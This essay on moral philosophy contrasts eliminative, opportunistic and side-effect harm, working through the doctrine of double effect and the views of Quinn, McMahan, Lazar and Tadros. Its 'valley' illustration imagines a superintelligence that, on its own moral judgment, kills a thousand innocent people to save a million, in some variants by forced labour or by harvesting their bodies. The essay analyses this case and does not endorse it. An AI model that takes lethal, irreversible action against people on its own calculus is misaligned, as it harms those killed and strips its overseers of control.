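# Eliminative and opportunistic harm: when a superintelligence removes people or uses them

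## What is the difference between removing people and using them?

Moral philosophers ask when, if ever, an agent may injure or kill people who have done nothing to lose their protection from harm. Most who write on this question think the answer depends on the part the victims play in the agent's plan, as well as on the numbers involved. Eliminative harm is killing or injuring people because they are in the way. In opportunistic harm, the agent uses people for some benefit and harms them in the process. Many philosophers hold that opportunistic harm is harder to justify. They developed the distinction for self-defence, medicine and war, but it is also relevant to a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Such a system might pursue some large end because it judged that end morally right, and it might find people in its way or find them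 useful.

### Three ways a plan can harm someone

The simplest case of harm as a side effect is the diverted trolley. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. The engineer foresees the workman's death, but that death does not help save the five. If the workman jumped clear, the five would still be saved.

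McMahan's *Nonresponsible Killers* (2018) gives an example of elimination. Someone running from a murderer has to cross a narrow, wobbly public bridge where an innocent hiker is standing, and shakes it until she falls to her death. The plan depends on something happening to the hiker, because she has to come off the bridge. Yet the fugitive gains nothing from her having been there, and would much rather have found the bridge empty. Philosophers call someone in the hiker's position an obstructor, meaning a person whose body or location blocks what the agent needs to do. Her death is instead a side effect in McMahan's variant of the case, where the fugitive simply runs onto the bridge, foreseeing that this will shake her off but ready to leap over her if she hangs on.

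The standard example of opportunistic use is a surgeon who could save five patients by taking another person's organs. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes this as harming one person as a means of saving five. Without that person, the surgeon would have no organs to transplant. Pushing someone in front of a trolley so that their body stops it uses a person in the same way.

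A small change in circumstances can turn one of these kinds of harm into another. McMahan borrows some cases from Amir Saemi and Philip Atkins in which a man can stop a murderer only by shooting him. If an innocent person stands behind the murderer and the bullet goes through both of them, her death is a side effect. If she stands in front and the gun is too weak to shoot through her, the man must shoot her first to get her out of the way, so he eliminates her as an obstructor. The case is harder to classify if she stands in front and the gun is strong enough to shoot through her, because the bullet has to pass through her but the man doesn't need her to fall.

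### Why the doctrine of double effect does not separate them

The doctrine of double effect, the best-known principle in this area, draws a different distinction. It holds that an agent may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The good must still be large enough to make up for the harm. Catholic tradition never permits killing the innocent as a means, while a secular version may hold only that such killing needs a stronger justification than killing as a side effect.

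The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* uses the common example of two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target, foreseeing that just as many civilians will die. Under the doctrine, the terror bombing is wrong, but the tactical bombing may be permissible. Not every harm that is foreseen but unintended is permissible, however. A doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not justify the death by calling it a side effect.

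The doctrine therefore distinguishes the engineer from the surgeon and from the fugitive who shakes the bridge, since the fugitive escapes by getting the hiker off it. But it does not distinguish the surgeon from the fugitive. McMahan makes this point against Helen Frowe, a philosopher of self-defence who had written that harming a threatening person does not treat that person as a mere means. McMahan replies that using someone is only one way of harming them as a means, and that killing a person to be rid of them is another.

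The agent doesn't need the victim's death in either case. The surgeon needs organs and the fugitive needs a clear bridge, and both might be glad if the victim survived. Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine of double effect still covers both cases. It applies when an agent deliberately involves someone in something that furthers the agent's purpose, and the person is harmed as a result. Quinn called this direct agency. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), he traced its wrongness to a presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes, and he suggested that profiting from a victim's presence might be harder to justify than removing an obstacle.

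### Would the agent have done as well without the victim?

An informal way to see the difference that the doctrine misses is to ask whether the agent would have done as well had the victim never existed. The fugitive would have, but the surgeon would not. Seth Lazar, a philosopher of war, defines the two kinds of killing in nearly these terms in his book *Sparing Civilians*, as quoted in *Eliminative Killing and the Targeting of Non-Combatants* (Walen, 2018). On Lazar's account, I kill you eliminatively when I aim only at ends that I could have reached just as easily "had you been absent", and opportunistically when I treat you as a resource.

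Lazar takes most of his examples from war. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war, he writes that an air force that bombs a city to break its people's will needs those people there to frighten, whereas soldiers usually kill enemy soldiers to solve a problem that the enemy soldiers themselves pose. Lazar counts even the killing of civilians as eliminative when it is done to cut the enemy's production, because the attacker gains nothing from their presence and wants only to end what they contribute.

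The question has two weaknesses. The first is that, asked on its own, it puts side effects and eliminations in one class, because the engineer in the trolley case would also have done as well had the workman never existed. Tramel (2017), in a review of *Sparing Civilians*, accordingly counts the diverted trolley as eliminative killing. To separate the two, we also have to ask whether the plan requires anything to happen to the victim. It does when the fugitive shakes the bridge, but not when the engineer diverts the trolley onto the side track. In what follows, "eliminative" covers only harm that an agent inflicts to remove an obstacle, threat or difficulty, so the workman's death counts as a side effect.

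The other weakness is that the question can miss cases of use. Suppose a man under fire has a sandbag within reach that would stop the bullets, but he pulls a passer-by in front of him instead. He would have been just as safe had she never existed, yet he has plainly used her. Tadros (2018), in *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, chooses the word "manipulative" over Lazar's "opportunistic" because he thinks the main objection is that the killer uses people, whether or not they have created a new opportunity for the killer to exploit. So the question is a good rule of thumb but probably not a definition. Jonathan Quong has proposed a more exact test, which also takes the victim's property into account.

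These writers agree about most of the standard cases but not about what to call them.

| Writer | Removing a person | Using a person | What the writer stresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren Quinn | Elimination | Exploitation | Whether the agent benefits from the victim's presence or removes a difficulty that the victim presents |
| Helen Frowe | Eliminative killing | Exploitative killing | The attitude that an innocent person is a tool for others' gain |
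| Seth Lazar | Eliminative killing | Opportunistic killing | Whether the killer could have reached the same ends in the victim's absence |
| Victor Tadros | Eliminative killing | Manipulative killing | That the killer uses the victim, with or without a new opportunity |

The word "bystander" causes more confusion than any of the words in the table. In ordinary speech the hiker on the bridge is an innocent bystander, and Judith Thomson, who introduced the obstructor into the debate, described such a person as one. Frowe defines a bystander as someone who in no way endangers the agent, but whom the agent could harm to good effect. This excludes the hiker, because a person blocking the only escape route does endanger the agent. By her definition, killing a bystander always means using one. McMahan objects that people ordinarily apply the word to civilians who die as a side effect of an attack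 on a military target, and that an argument built on Frowe's definition depends on how we use words. In this report, a bystander is a person who neither threatens nor blocks anyone, so the hiker is an obstructor and the workman is a bystander.

### Liability and the lesser evil

None of this shows whether a killing is permissible. Philosophers usually look for one of two justifications, liability or lesser evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs the trolley case with one in which a jealous attacker is trying to murder someone who can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. The attacker is liable to the harm, which means that in these circumstances he has no right against it. He may not fight back, and he cannot complain or claim compensation afterwards. The workman on the side track keeps his right against being killed. If the engineer may kill him, the justification is lesser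 evil, because killing him prevents a much greater harm.

Because the workman's right survives, a small net gain in lives saved is not enough to justify killing him. Parry observes in *The Scope of the Means Principle* that it seems permissible to divert a trolley from five people towards one, but not from five towards four. Many also think that someone owes the workman's family compensation, and a few argue that he may use force to resist.

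Philosophers disagree about how a person becomes liable. On one view, people forfeit a right they used to have, typically through their actions. On a broader view, which the encyclopedia associates with Tadros, people are liable to whatever burdens they have a duty to bear. Similarly, taxpayers who have done no wrong have no right to keep all their income.

Liability and the mode of harm can vary independently. The grenade and the shaken bridge both remove someone, but the attacker is liable and the hiker is not. Many non-consequentialists, who hold that the rightness of an act depends on more than its results, believe that the mode also affects how much good is needed to justify a harm as the lesser evil. They require a larger good to justify using someone than to justify harming someone without using them.

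### The valley

The following case is this reference's own illustration. A superintelligence has designed a set of works that will save a million people who would otherwise die, and it pursues the project because it judges it right. The works can operate in only one river valley, where a thousand people live. These people did nothing to put the million in danger and have not agreed to give up anything for them. In every variant of the case, the works run, the million live, and the thousand die, as the superintelligence knew they would.

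In case (a), the works are already built, and the thousand people guard the room that controls them. They refuse to let the machine start the works, so it kills them to reach the controls. If the room had been empty, the machine would have started the works without harming anyone.

(b) In the site case, the thousand people live on the only ground that can support the works. They threaten nobody and offer no resistance. The machine clears the ground, which kills them. It needs the land they live on but has no use for the people.

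(c) The machine has a site, materials and a design, but no labour. It forces the thousand people to do the building, and they die from the work. If the valley had been empty, the works would never have been built.

(d) The works run on something that the machine takes from the thousand people's bodies by killing them. In one version, this is living human tissue, for which the machine has no substitute. In the other, it is only carbon and water, which the machine could have found elsewhere with slightly more effort.

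**(e) The flood.** Nobody lives on the site, and the thousand live in the valley below it. When work on the site starts, it releases a large volume of water down the valley and drowns them. The machine gains nothing from their presence and has no need to move them. It would have released the same water at the same time if the lower valley had been empty.

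## Why does Quinn think it worse to profit from a victim's presence?

Warren Quinn drew his distinction between removing people and profiting from them while trying to solve an older problem. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect need a way to tell which harms an agent intends and which the agent merely foresees. This is difficult even in cases they regard as obvious.

### The problem of closeness

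Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a terror bomber only needs the enemy government to believe that the civilians are dead until it surrenders. If they came back to life after the war, his plan would have worked just as well. So he can claim that he intended only that they seem dead, and foresaw that they would actually die.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, compare this bomber with an older example of Philippa Foot's. A large man leading a party of explorers out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth. Floodwater is rising behind him, and the explorers have a stick of dynamite. In one version, his head is outside, so he would survive if they left him alone. Foot imagined the explorers arguing that they wanted only to blast him out of the opening, and that his death was a side effect. She thought the argument ridiculous, but it has the same form as the bomber's.

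The natural reply is that some harms are so close to what an agent intends that they count as intended too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution of how close is close enough. The reply may also rule out acts that some defenders of the doctrine want to permit. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes someone who can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas think that the defender can do this while intending only to incapacitate the attacker. But if making civilians seem dead by bombing them is so close to killing them that their deaths count as intended, the same is probably true of incapacitating a man with a flame-thrower.

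### Involving people in a plan

Quinn avoided the problem by asking what the agent clearly does intend for the victims, and whether they come to harm from that, rather than whether the agent intends the harm itself. The agency is direct if the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement is useful, and this contributes to their harm. It is indirect if the agent intends nothing of this kind for the victims, or if what the agent intends for them doesn't contribute to their harm.

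The terror bomber may say he doesn't want anyone dead, but he must admit that he wants his bombs to strike those people, because that is how he means to frighten their government, and the bombs kill them. The explorers must admit that they want the explosion to move the man. We don't need to settle whether either intends a death. By contrast, a bomber who destroys an arms factory, knowing that people who live nearby will die, has no plan for those people. Similarly, Quinn thought that someone who shoots through a hostage to hit the criminal behind need not be harming the hostage directly, since the shooter would fire the same shot if the hostage weren't there.

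Quinn chose the word "involve" carefully, with an example from David Lewis in mind. A bomber's enemies see explosions over a city from far away and conclude that he has destroyed it. The explosions come an instant before the bombs kill anyone, so the bomber seems to need no physical effect on the civilians. Quinn answered that the bomber still needs to explode bombs over them, which involves them in something. Fischer and colleagues then replaced the explosions with an optical illusion that the plane produces on its final approach, when nothing can stop the bombs from dropping. It is hard to see how an illusion involves the civilians, so this bomber's agency appears to be indirect, yet the killing is no easier to justify. The case is contrived, but it suggests that "involving" has some of the same difficulties as "closeness".

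Quinn also held that direct agency counts against an act only if the act would infringe one of the victim's rights regardless of what the agent intended. Without this restriction, the doctrine would apply to a commander who sends soldiers into a just battle, or to a court that summons someone for jury duty. Where the victim does have such a right, Quinn thought that direct agency makes that right harder to override.

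### Quinn's two kinds of direct agency

Quinn tested his definition on three pairs of cases, including the bombers. In the next pair, doctors don't have the resources to deal fully with a new and deadly disease. One group treats the patients who are easiest to cure and leaves the stubborn cases. Another group leaves the stubborn cases untreated to learn how the disease develops. The second group needs its patients to stay ill, so its agency is direct even though it only withholds treatment. In the last pair, one surgeon removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, knowing that the fetus will die. Another performs a craniotomy, crushing the skull of a fetus that is stuck during birth, because the mother will otherwise die. Of these two, Quinn counted only the craniotomy as direct agency.

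The two surgeons contrast much less strikingly than the two bombers. According to Muir's *A Defence of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2001), Quinn attributed this partly to the victim's role. The terror bomber and the observing doctors benefit from their victims' presence. Without stubborn cases, the doctors would have nothing to observe. The craniotomy surgeon, by contrast, acts to remove the fetus because its presence is the problem.

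According to Muir, Quinn labels the bomber and the observing doctors "direct and opportunistic" and the craniotomy "direct and eliminative". Some summaries of Quinn's paper call opportunistic agency "exploitation", but Quinn used the word "opportunistic" before Lazar did.

This suggests that harm as a side effect is the easiest to justify, removing someone is harder, and profiting from someone's presence is the hardest. Quinn ranked the last two tentatively, to explain why one pair of cases feels different from the others. That is a fairly weak basis, but others have since relied on the ranking a good deal. Walen calls it the standard line, and *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015) recounts how Jonathan Quong has used the division to defend killing innocent people who threaten one's life. In the valley, the superintelligence would need the strongest justification to work the thousand people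 to death, a weaker one to kill the guards, and the weakest to release the flood.

### What the agent presumes about the victim

Quinn thought direct agency was worse because of the agent's attitude toward the victims. Any agent who kills people in pursuit of a goal, even as a side effect, treats them as if their deaths mattered less than the goal, and Quinn found even this presumption questionable. A direct agent also presumes that the victim "may be cast in some role that serves the agent's goal". Such an agent sees the victims as material for a plan and treats them as though they were "then and there for his purposes".

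Quinn based this view on an ideal he took from Kant, of a community in which nobody has to serve a purpose they can't share. He held that if someone can be useful to a project only by giving up life, bodily integrity or freedom, there is a strong presumption that they should serve voluntarily or not at all.

He illustrated the point with bomb shelters. If the civilians had effective shelters, the terror bomber could succeed only if they chose not to use them, willingly giving him what he needed. The factory bomber wouldn't care whether they took shelter. Quinn concluded that the terror bomber, unlike the factory bomber, exacts a service from his victims.

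This reasoning fits the terror bomber well. It fits the fugitive who shakes the hiker off the bridge much less well, and the ranking depends on how much less. The fugitive sees the hiker as an obstacle to his purposes and doesn't presume that she is there to serve them. Muir reports that Quinn thought the idea of use still applied to the craniotomy, though less obviously. This is understandable, since the surgeon wants something to happen to the fetus, and it is useful because it happens to that fetus. But it only undoes a problem that the fetus's presence created, so the surgeon ends up no better placed than if there had been nothing to remove.

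Quinn's presumption has two parts. The first is that the agent may decide what happens to another person's body for the sake of a goal that this person doesn't share. The fugitive presumes this as much as the terror bomber does. The second is that the agent may take whatever benefit the person's presence offers, and only the terror bomber presumes this. So "material to be shaped" describes the fugitive's view of the hiker well enough, but "there for his purposes" does not.

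Quinn's ranking requires that deciding what happens to someone's body and taking the benefit both contribute to the wrong. If only the deciding mattered, removing people would be as hard to justify as using them. If only the benefit mattered, removing people would be no worse than harming them as a side effect, and Quinn would lose the contrast between the two surgeons. Counting both is coherent, and probably the best way to read him, but it makes the ranking depend on a distinction within the presumption that his talk of roles and purposes tends to blur.

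The shelter example has the same problem. The fugitive would be delighted if the hiker walked off the bridge, and he would mind if she refused. So he too depends on her cooperation, or else on force. But he wants her to go away, and it would be strange to call that a service.

### Is the definition too wide?

The best-known counterexample to Quinn's definition also concerns someone who is in the way. In Fischer and colleagues' story, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library but would feel awkward with Sam sitting nearby, so he tells Sam a lie about music at a coffeehouse. Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunk driver hits and kills him. Jack deliberately got Sam out of the library because Sam's absence would help him, and Sam died as a result. The lie also violated Sam's right not to be deceived. This literally meets the definition of harmful direct agency, yet Jack is hardly the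 sort of agent the doctrine is meant to condemn.

An obvious repair is to apply the doctrine only to harm that the agent foresees. Quinn probably took this for granted, and Nelkin and Rickless (2014), in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, write it into their own version. So Fischer and colleagues change the story so that Jack knows drunk drivers are racing in the area and foresees that one of them will kill Sam. His agency is still direct by Quinn's definition. They reject this classification because they think Jack's motives have the same structure as the factory bomber's.

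Quinn could require that the harm come from exactly the thing that serves the agent's purpose, but a requirement strict enough to exclude Jack's case would arguably exclude the terror bomber's too, which brings back the problem of closeness. Jack needs Sam out of the library, which he could have achieved in many harmless ways. The bomber likewise needs only the appearance of death, which good enough special effects could have produced harmlessly.

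A better reply is to accept that Jack's agency in the revised story is direct. His plan works only if Sam leaves, whereas the factory bomber's plan works even if nothing happens to the people nearby. Jack gets Sam to leave by a route that Jack expects to be fatal, which is much closer to what the fugitive does to the hiker. But Jack would have been just as happy to find the library empty, so his agency is eliminative, and that may be why it feels wrong to class him with a terror bomber.

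The case is a more serious problem for Quinn's rationale. Fischer and colleagues observe that Jack need not be using Sam, and might even have explained why he wanted Sam to leave. If they are right, direct agency doesn't always involve using the victim, so a presumption that victims exist for the agent's purposes can't explain why all direct agency is worse.

Fischer and colleagues also attack the claim that harm through direct agency is harder to justify than harm through indirect agency, using cases in which a bomb threatens valuable books. In one, we send Mary, who knows nothing of the danger, to carry away the box containing the bomb, and it kills her once the books are safe. In another, we carry the bomb to the far end of the library, put it on the table where Mary is working, and run. Only the first case is direct agency, but they judge the two killings equally hard to justify.

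This isn't a very good test, because nobody may kill Mary for the sake of books in either way. Both justifications fall so far short that it is hard to feel one is weaker. A better test would replace the books with five people who can't be saved any other way. Many people would then see a difference between moving the bomb away from the five and towards Mary, which looks rather like diverting the trolley, and sending her unawares to carry the bomb off, which looks more like pushing someone in front of the trolley.

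Quinn has no such reply to another version, in which we give Mary a steel case and ask her to put the books in it, foreseeing that the bomb will probably kill her. She forgets our request, picks up the bomb instead, and dies carrying it away. What we intended for her never happened, so it didn't contribute to her death, and our agency is indirect by Quinn's definition. Her mistake would therefore make our conduct easier to justify. A terror bomber who aimed at a school and hit a hospital would benefit in the same way.

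McMahan's revision deals with this by looking at what the agent intends and believes, rather than at how the harm actually comes about. He counts an act as potentially harmful direct agency if the agent means it to affect or involve a person in the agent's plans, and if at least one of these is true of an effect that the agent strictly intends:

- it is itself bad for the person;
- the agent believes that, under another description, it is bad for the person; or
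- the agent believes that, in the circumstances, it is enough to cause the person significant harm or a high probability of such harm.

The terror bomber meets the last condition even if he misses, because he believes that bombs landing on civilians will kill or injure them. Jack meets it if he knows about the race, but not if he has no idea of the danger.

McMahan also objects to Quinn's restriction of his view to acts that infringe a right. In one case, a man asks his wealthy uncle to go out in the rain and close the car windows. The uncle has a one-in-a-million chance of being struck by lightning, and he is struck. In a second version, the man makes the same request because he wants to inherit and hopes for the lightning. The request violates no right in the innocent version, and Quinn can't say that the hope alone turns it into a violation, since on his view intention matters only where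 a right is already at stake. So he can't count the hopeful nephew's act as worse than the innocent one.

McMahan proposes replacing the restriction with "nullifiers", facts that cancel the usual significance of intention, such as the victim's consent or guilt. Jury duty is unobjectionable because the juror has a moral duty to do what the court intends. McMahan also needs a nullifier to explain why the defender may fire the flame-thrower, because without the restriction, firing it counts as direct agency. He relies on the attacker's guilt, but admits that this leaves the killing of an innocent attacker unexplained.

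A defender of Quinn could say that the greedy nephew is nasty but does nothing impermissible. Asking a relative to close some car windows doesn't obviously become impermissible because of what the nephew hopes will follow. McMahan has a harder case, in which a passer-by finds an accident victim who will die within a day unless he gets first aid at once. Helping him carries a one-in-ten-thousand risk of catching a fatal disease. She is ready to take that risk until she sees the victim's donor card, then holds back so that two of her friends can have his organs.

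Quinn had considered this sort of change of mind and concluded that it violates no right, because a bad reason can't create a duty to help where none existed. McMahan answers that no such duty is needed. The passer-by may still refuse to help because of the risk, but she may not refuse in order to get the organs. Nelkin and Rickless defend what they call an "independent right" rationale, in contrast to Quinn's "dependent right" one. If people have an independent right against harmful direct agency, it could explain what is wrong with the passer-by's choice, but accepting that right means giving up Quinn's idea that intention only strengthens rights people already have.

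McMahan's definition doesn't support the claim that using people is worse than removing them, because the fugitive who shakes the bridge and the bomber who terrorises a city both fully meet it. Any reason for thinking the bomber worse has to come from the attitude that Quinn described.

### Does the direct agent presume anything extra?

In *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Reibetanz takes that attitude to be a state of mind, which she calls the user attitude. On her reading of Quinn, it is wrong to act on an intention to the extent that this attitude sustains and explains it. She imagines a surgeon who would happily kill one patient for organs to save five, but holds back because a senior colleague would disapprove and he wants a promotion. He is right not to kill the patient, but his decision is wrong on this rationale, because he wouldn't have had this reason for holding back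 if he hadn't regarded the patient as available for use. On his way home, angry with himself for letting the five die, he diverts a runaway trolley to save five other people. The user attitude also helps to explain this act, which most people think is permissible.

Reibetanz gives the best answer to this in a footnote, where she suggests that Quinn may have been objecting to a way of treating people rather than to a state of mind. The surgeon's motives are bad, but he doesn't take the patient's organs, and when he diverts the trolley he doesn't use the person on the other track. She thinks this reading has its own flaw, because it would make it wrong to benefit people as a means without giving them the chance to consent. But Quinn requires service to be voluntary only where it would deprive people of something their rights protect, such as life or freedom, and someone who benefits from another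 person's plan need not lose anything of that kind. The reading also makes the account easier to apply to a superintelligence, since we could examine what its plan requires of people without first knowing how it regards them.

Steinhoff (2018), in *Wild Goose Chase*, denies that there is any extra presumption. Suppose a villain will kill ten children unless Steinhoff slaps the innocent man next to him. If Steinhoff slaps the man, he uses him as a means of saving the children. But he still thinks the man has a right not to be slapped, which saving ten children overrides. He doesn't think the man exists for his purposes or the children's. Suppose instead that the villain demands only a slapping movement of the hand, and the man happens to be in its path. Steinhoff could feel the same regret and make the same apology in both cases. He adds that people who ask a stranger for the time also use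 the stranger as a means, and do nothing wrong.

Telling a stranger the time deprives the stranger of nothing that their rights protect, so Quinn can set the example aside. The slap is a harder case for him because it shows that a direct agent can respect the victim in every ordinary sense. But if Quinn's point is about how the victim is treated, the agent's respect doesn't settle the matter. Quinn can grant that the benefit to ten children justifies either slap, since his doctrine requires only a stronger justification for direct agency. To find a difference, we would need a case where the harm is large enough, and the benefit small enough, to put the justification in doubt.

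Steinhoff also objects to counting presumptions. People generally think it bad to die in vain. An agent who harms someone as a side effect presumes that he may inflict a harm that serves no purpose, and the terror bomber doesn't need to presume that. So each agent makes two presumptions, and Quinn still has to show that the one he points to is the important one. Fischer and colleagues say something similar about Mary at her table, whose death seems so objectionable partly because it is useless.

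Counting settles nothing. But if the uselessness of a harm weighed as heavily against it as Quinn's presumption does, the surgeon who takes one person's organs to save five would have as good a case as the engineer who diverts the trolley. Few people believe that, so Quinn can appeal to the cases to support giving his presumption more weight. He then can't also use the presumption as independent support for what we think about the cases.

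Steinhoff's most instructive objection is to Quinn's bomb shelter example. Quinn thought that only the terror bomber depends on his victims' cooperation. Steinhoff supposes instead that the people near the arms factory have anti-aircraft guns and could shoot the bomber down. The factory bomber can then succeed only if they choose not to fire. He too depends on their cooperation, so the shelter example does not distinguish the two bombers.

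Quinn's best response is to ask whether the agent profits from the victims' presence, rather than from their cooperation. If the people near the factory had never existed, there would have been no guns and the bombing would have gone ahead, but if nobody had lived in the city, the terror bomber would have had no plan. This restores the difference between terror bombing and bombing the factory, but it does little to show why removing someone should be worse than harming someone as a side effect. The hiker on the bridge is like the people with the guns, because the fugitive only needs her to stop preventing his escape.

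## How does Tadros explain the wrong of using people?

Quinn explained the wrong of using people by what the agent presumes about them. Victor Tadros, a legal philosopher at the University of Warwick, instead asks whether those people had a duty to serve the goal that the agent makes them serve.

Tadros developed this view in *The Ends of Harm* (2011), a book about punishment. He thinks that wrongdoers' suffering is not good in itself and that only preventing crime could justify punishing them. But a state that locks up one person to deter others from crime seems to be using that person for everyone else's benefit. So he needed a principle that explains why using people is normally wrong, with an exception that permits punishment.

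### The means principle

In *Wrongdoing Without Motives*, Walen quotes Tadros's first statement of the means principle. We may sometimes pursue a good end even if this does some lesser harm to others as a side effect, but we may not pursue it by using others as a means. Consent or the right kind of duty normally lifts this prohibition.

The principle isn't absolute. Tadros treats it as a multiplier on the significance of a harm, and he would accept killing one person as a means of saving a million. That doesn't settle whether the forced labour in the valley is justified, because the superintelligence there saves only a thousand people for each one it kills. The forced labour would be justified if using someone made a death count a hundred times as much, but not if it made a death count ten thousand times as much, though killing one person to save a million would still be justified.

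Tadros also holds that agents use people by forming plans in which those people serve as tools. The alternative view is that agents use people who in fact play the causal part of a means, whatever the agents had in mind. Walen thinks Tadros's account makes too much of motives. In one of his arguments, Tadros imagines an asteroid that either knocks a trolley away from five people and towards one, or knocks a large man into the trolley's path. We regret the death equally in either case, so Tadros infers that the causal pattern alone can't be what troubles us when a person does these things. Walen replies that asteroids don't violate rights. That seems correct, and so people may still have a right not to play a certain causal part, whatever the agent's reasons.

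### Serving someone else's end

Tadros gave his fullest explanation of the principle in a 2015 article, *Wrongful Intentions Without Closeness*, which Steinhoff quotes at length. He starts from a person's right to set her own ends, even if they are not the best ones available. Someone who forces a woman at gunpoint to jump in front of a trolley makes her act for an end that she hasn't chosen and has no duty to pursue. Someone who pushes her bypasses her agency but still uses her body for that end. Tadros thinks the two wrongs are closely related, because she is entitled to decide both which ends she pursues and which ends her body is used for.

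Tadros argues that harming someone as a side effect is different from using them. An engineer who diverts a trolley doesn't require the workman on the side track to serve any end. The workman would have no duty to turn the trolley towards himself, but the engineer can justify diverting it without such a duty, as long as the harm is proportionate to the good.

Tadros says that killing enemy soldiers is useful because it ends the danger they pose, but that the killer need not be using them. In *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, a rough conference draft, he gives a second reason to distinguish removing a threat from using someone, based on a variation on a Robert Nozick case. A tornado blows a man down a well, and his falling body will kill a woman at the bottom. She can save herself by forcing either him or a bystander to divert the falling body. Tadros thinks the bystander might have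 to give up a finger to save her but not a leg, whereas the falling man would have to give up a leg. He argues that each of us benefits most from our own body, so we must also bear more of the burdens that come from it. He adds that she would be exploiting an opportunity that the person's presence gave her if she harmed the bystander, but not if she harmed the falling man.

This explanation works better for people who pose threats than for people who are merely in the way. Suppose the fugitive on the bridge had pointed a gun at the hiker and told her to jump. He would have forced her to act for the sake of his escape, so by Tadros's comparison with coercion, he seems to have used her. Tadros could answer that the fugitive gets nothing from her except a clear bridge, which he would have had if she had stayed at home. That is a good answer, but it relies on comparing the fugitive's position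 with what it would have been in her absence, and that comparison isn't part of the right to set one's own ends.

### When people owe the sacrifice

In *Response to Blumenson*, Tadros (2015) says that people lose the right not to be used only if they have a duty to serve the end in question, or would have one if they were able to pursue it. The second condition covers someone who can't act but whose body could do what is needed.

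The conference draft gives the argument from duty to liability:

1. If you have an enforceable duty to do something that will harm you, and I have standing to enforce it, then under some conditions I don't wrong you by forcing you to do it.
2. So you are liable to my forcing you.
3. If I do force you, I harm you without wronging you.
4. So you are liable to that harm.

A court that makes a man pay for an injury he caused leaves him worse off, but it doesn't wrong him. Tadros thinks duties to prevent harm work like duties to repair it. He admits that this argument covers only forcing people to act, and that justifying the use of someone's body needs a further step, which he attempts in the book.

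The exception applies only if the person has a duty to serve the particular end for which they are used. If I have promised to deliver a television to your house, I must bear the burden of the drive, but you can't impose the same burden on me for some other purpose. The harm must also be in proportion to the end. Tadros thinks a mother could kill the murderer of one of her children if that were the only way to protect another, but not for fun or to make a handbag from his skin. Anyone enforcing a duty may also have to try persuasion first, and perhaps intend to pay compensation afterwards.

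In another way the exception is wide, since it also covers people who have done nothing wrong. In a case Tadros calls Unread Letter, Veronica and Wilma each write to a hit man, Kev, telling him to kill Dan. Veronica's letter arrives, but Wilma's gets lost in the post. When Kev attacks, both women are standing nearby, as is Irene, who had no part in the plot. Tadros thinks that Dan may force even Irene to stop Kev if the burden on her is small, because everyone has a modest duty to rescue. Dan may impose a greater burden on Wilma, who tried to have him killed. He may impose the greatest on Veronica, because if she fails to stop Kev she will have killed Dan, while Wilma will only have let him die.

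Nozick would presumably have objected to what happens to Irene, because his libertarianism depended on doubting that there are enforceable duties to help. Tadros believes such duties are quite extensive, so his theory can allow the state to tax a healthy person for a hospital even though it forbids a surgeon to take that person's organs.

### Simultaneous Hit Men

Dan forces people to act, whereas the victim in Simultaneous Hit Men uses other people's bodies. Course notes from Pomona College quote this case from *The Ends of Harm*. Evelyn and Fred have each hired a hit man to kill Wayne, and the two killers arrive at the same moment. Because of where everyone is standing, Wayne can use Fred as a shield only against Evelyn's killer, and Evelyn only against Fred's. He does so, and Evelyn and Fred both die.

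Tadros starts with an easier case. According to Walen's (2012) review of the book, also titled *The Ends of Harm*, Tadros thinks that anyone who hires a killer has a duty to save the victim, if necessary by stepping into the line of fire. The victim or a third party may enforce that duty. So if everyone had been standing in the right places, Wayne would have been allowed to pull Fred in front of the killer Fred hired, and Evelyn in front of the killer she hired.

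Tadros thinks Wayne may also swap Fred and Evelyn, even though Fred would then die to stop a threat he had no part in. Fred already owed Wayne this sacrifice, and Evelyn is making it in his place, so he loses nothing in the exchange that he was entitled to keep.

The swap matters because Wayne is clearly using Fred. He needs Fred's body to stop a bullet, which is what the man in an earlier example wanted from the passer-by. Fred isn't part of the threat from Evelyn's killer or blocking Wayne's escape from it. If Wayne may do this to Fred but not to an innocent person standing in the same spot, what Fred owes must explain the difference.

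In the Pomona notes, a student asks what would happen if Fred had only hired someone to beat Wayne up. The lecturer guesses that Wayne could then use Fred to block punches but not bullets, which fits Tadros's view that Fred's duty limits how Wayne may use him. The lecturer also admits having little confidence in judgements about such stylised cases. That is fair, but the easier case is less exotic than the swap, and it is hard to deny that people have a duty to call off or block a killer they hired.

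Tadros uses the swap to get from self-defence to punishment. He argues that after a crime, an offender still owes the victim something, and can meet part of that duty by protecting the victim from future attacks. Offenders can discharge these duties for one another, and the state can organise the exchange by punishing them all to deter others. Ferzan (2013), in *Rethinking The Ends of Harm*, objects that this forces victims to hand their claims to the state, so a theory meant to avoid using offenders ends up using their victims. Tadros replies that victims usually gain from a system of punishment and have their own duties to protect other people. He tells the victims, as he tells Fred, that they owed it anyway. This is a fair reply as long as the duties have independent support, so the theory depends on its account of who owes what.

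### Profiting from someone without using them

Tadros objects mainly to using people, not to exploiting the opportunities they create, so he speaks of manipulative killing where Lazar speaks of opportunistic killing. The man who ignored the sandbag used a passer-by even though he didn't need the opportunity she provided. It should also be possible for an agent to exploit an opportunity that someone's presence created, and harm that person, without using anyone.

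In one such case, heavy snow has closed a side track, and the railway company clears it only because a workman has to go there to mend a signal. A few hours later, a trolley runs towards five people. The engineer diverts it onto the side track, where it kills the workman. If the workman had never existed, the track would still have been under snow and the five would have died. So the engineer has benefited from the workman's presence. Lazar asks whether the killer could have achieved the same ends in the victim's absence. If we take that question literally, we have to class this killing with the surgeon's.

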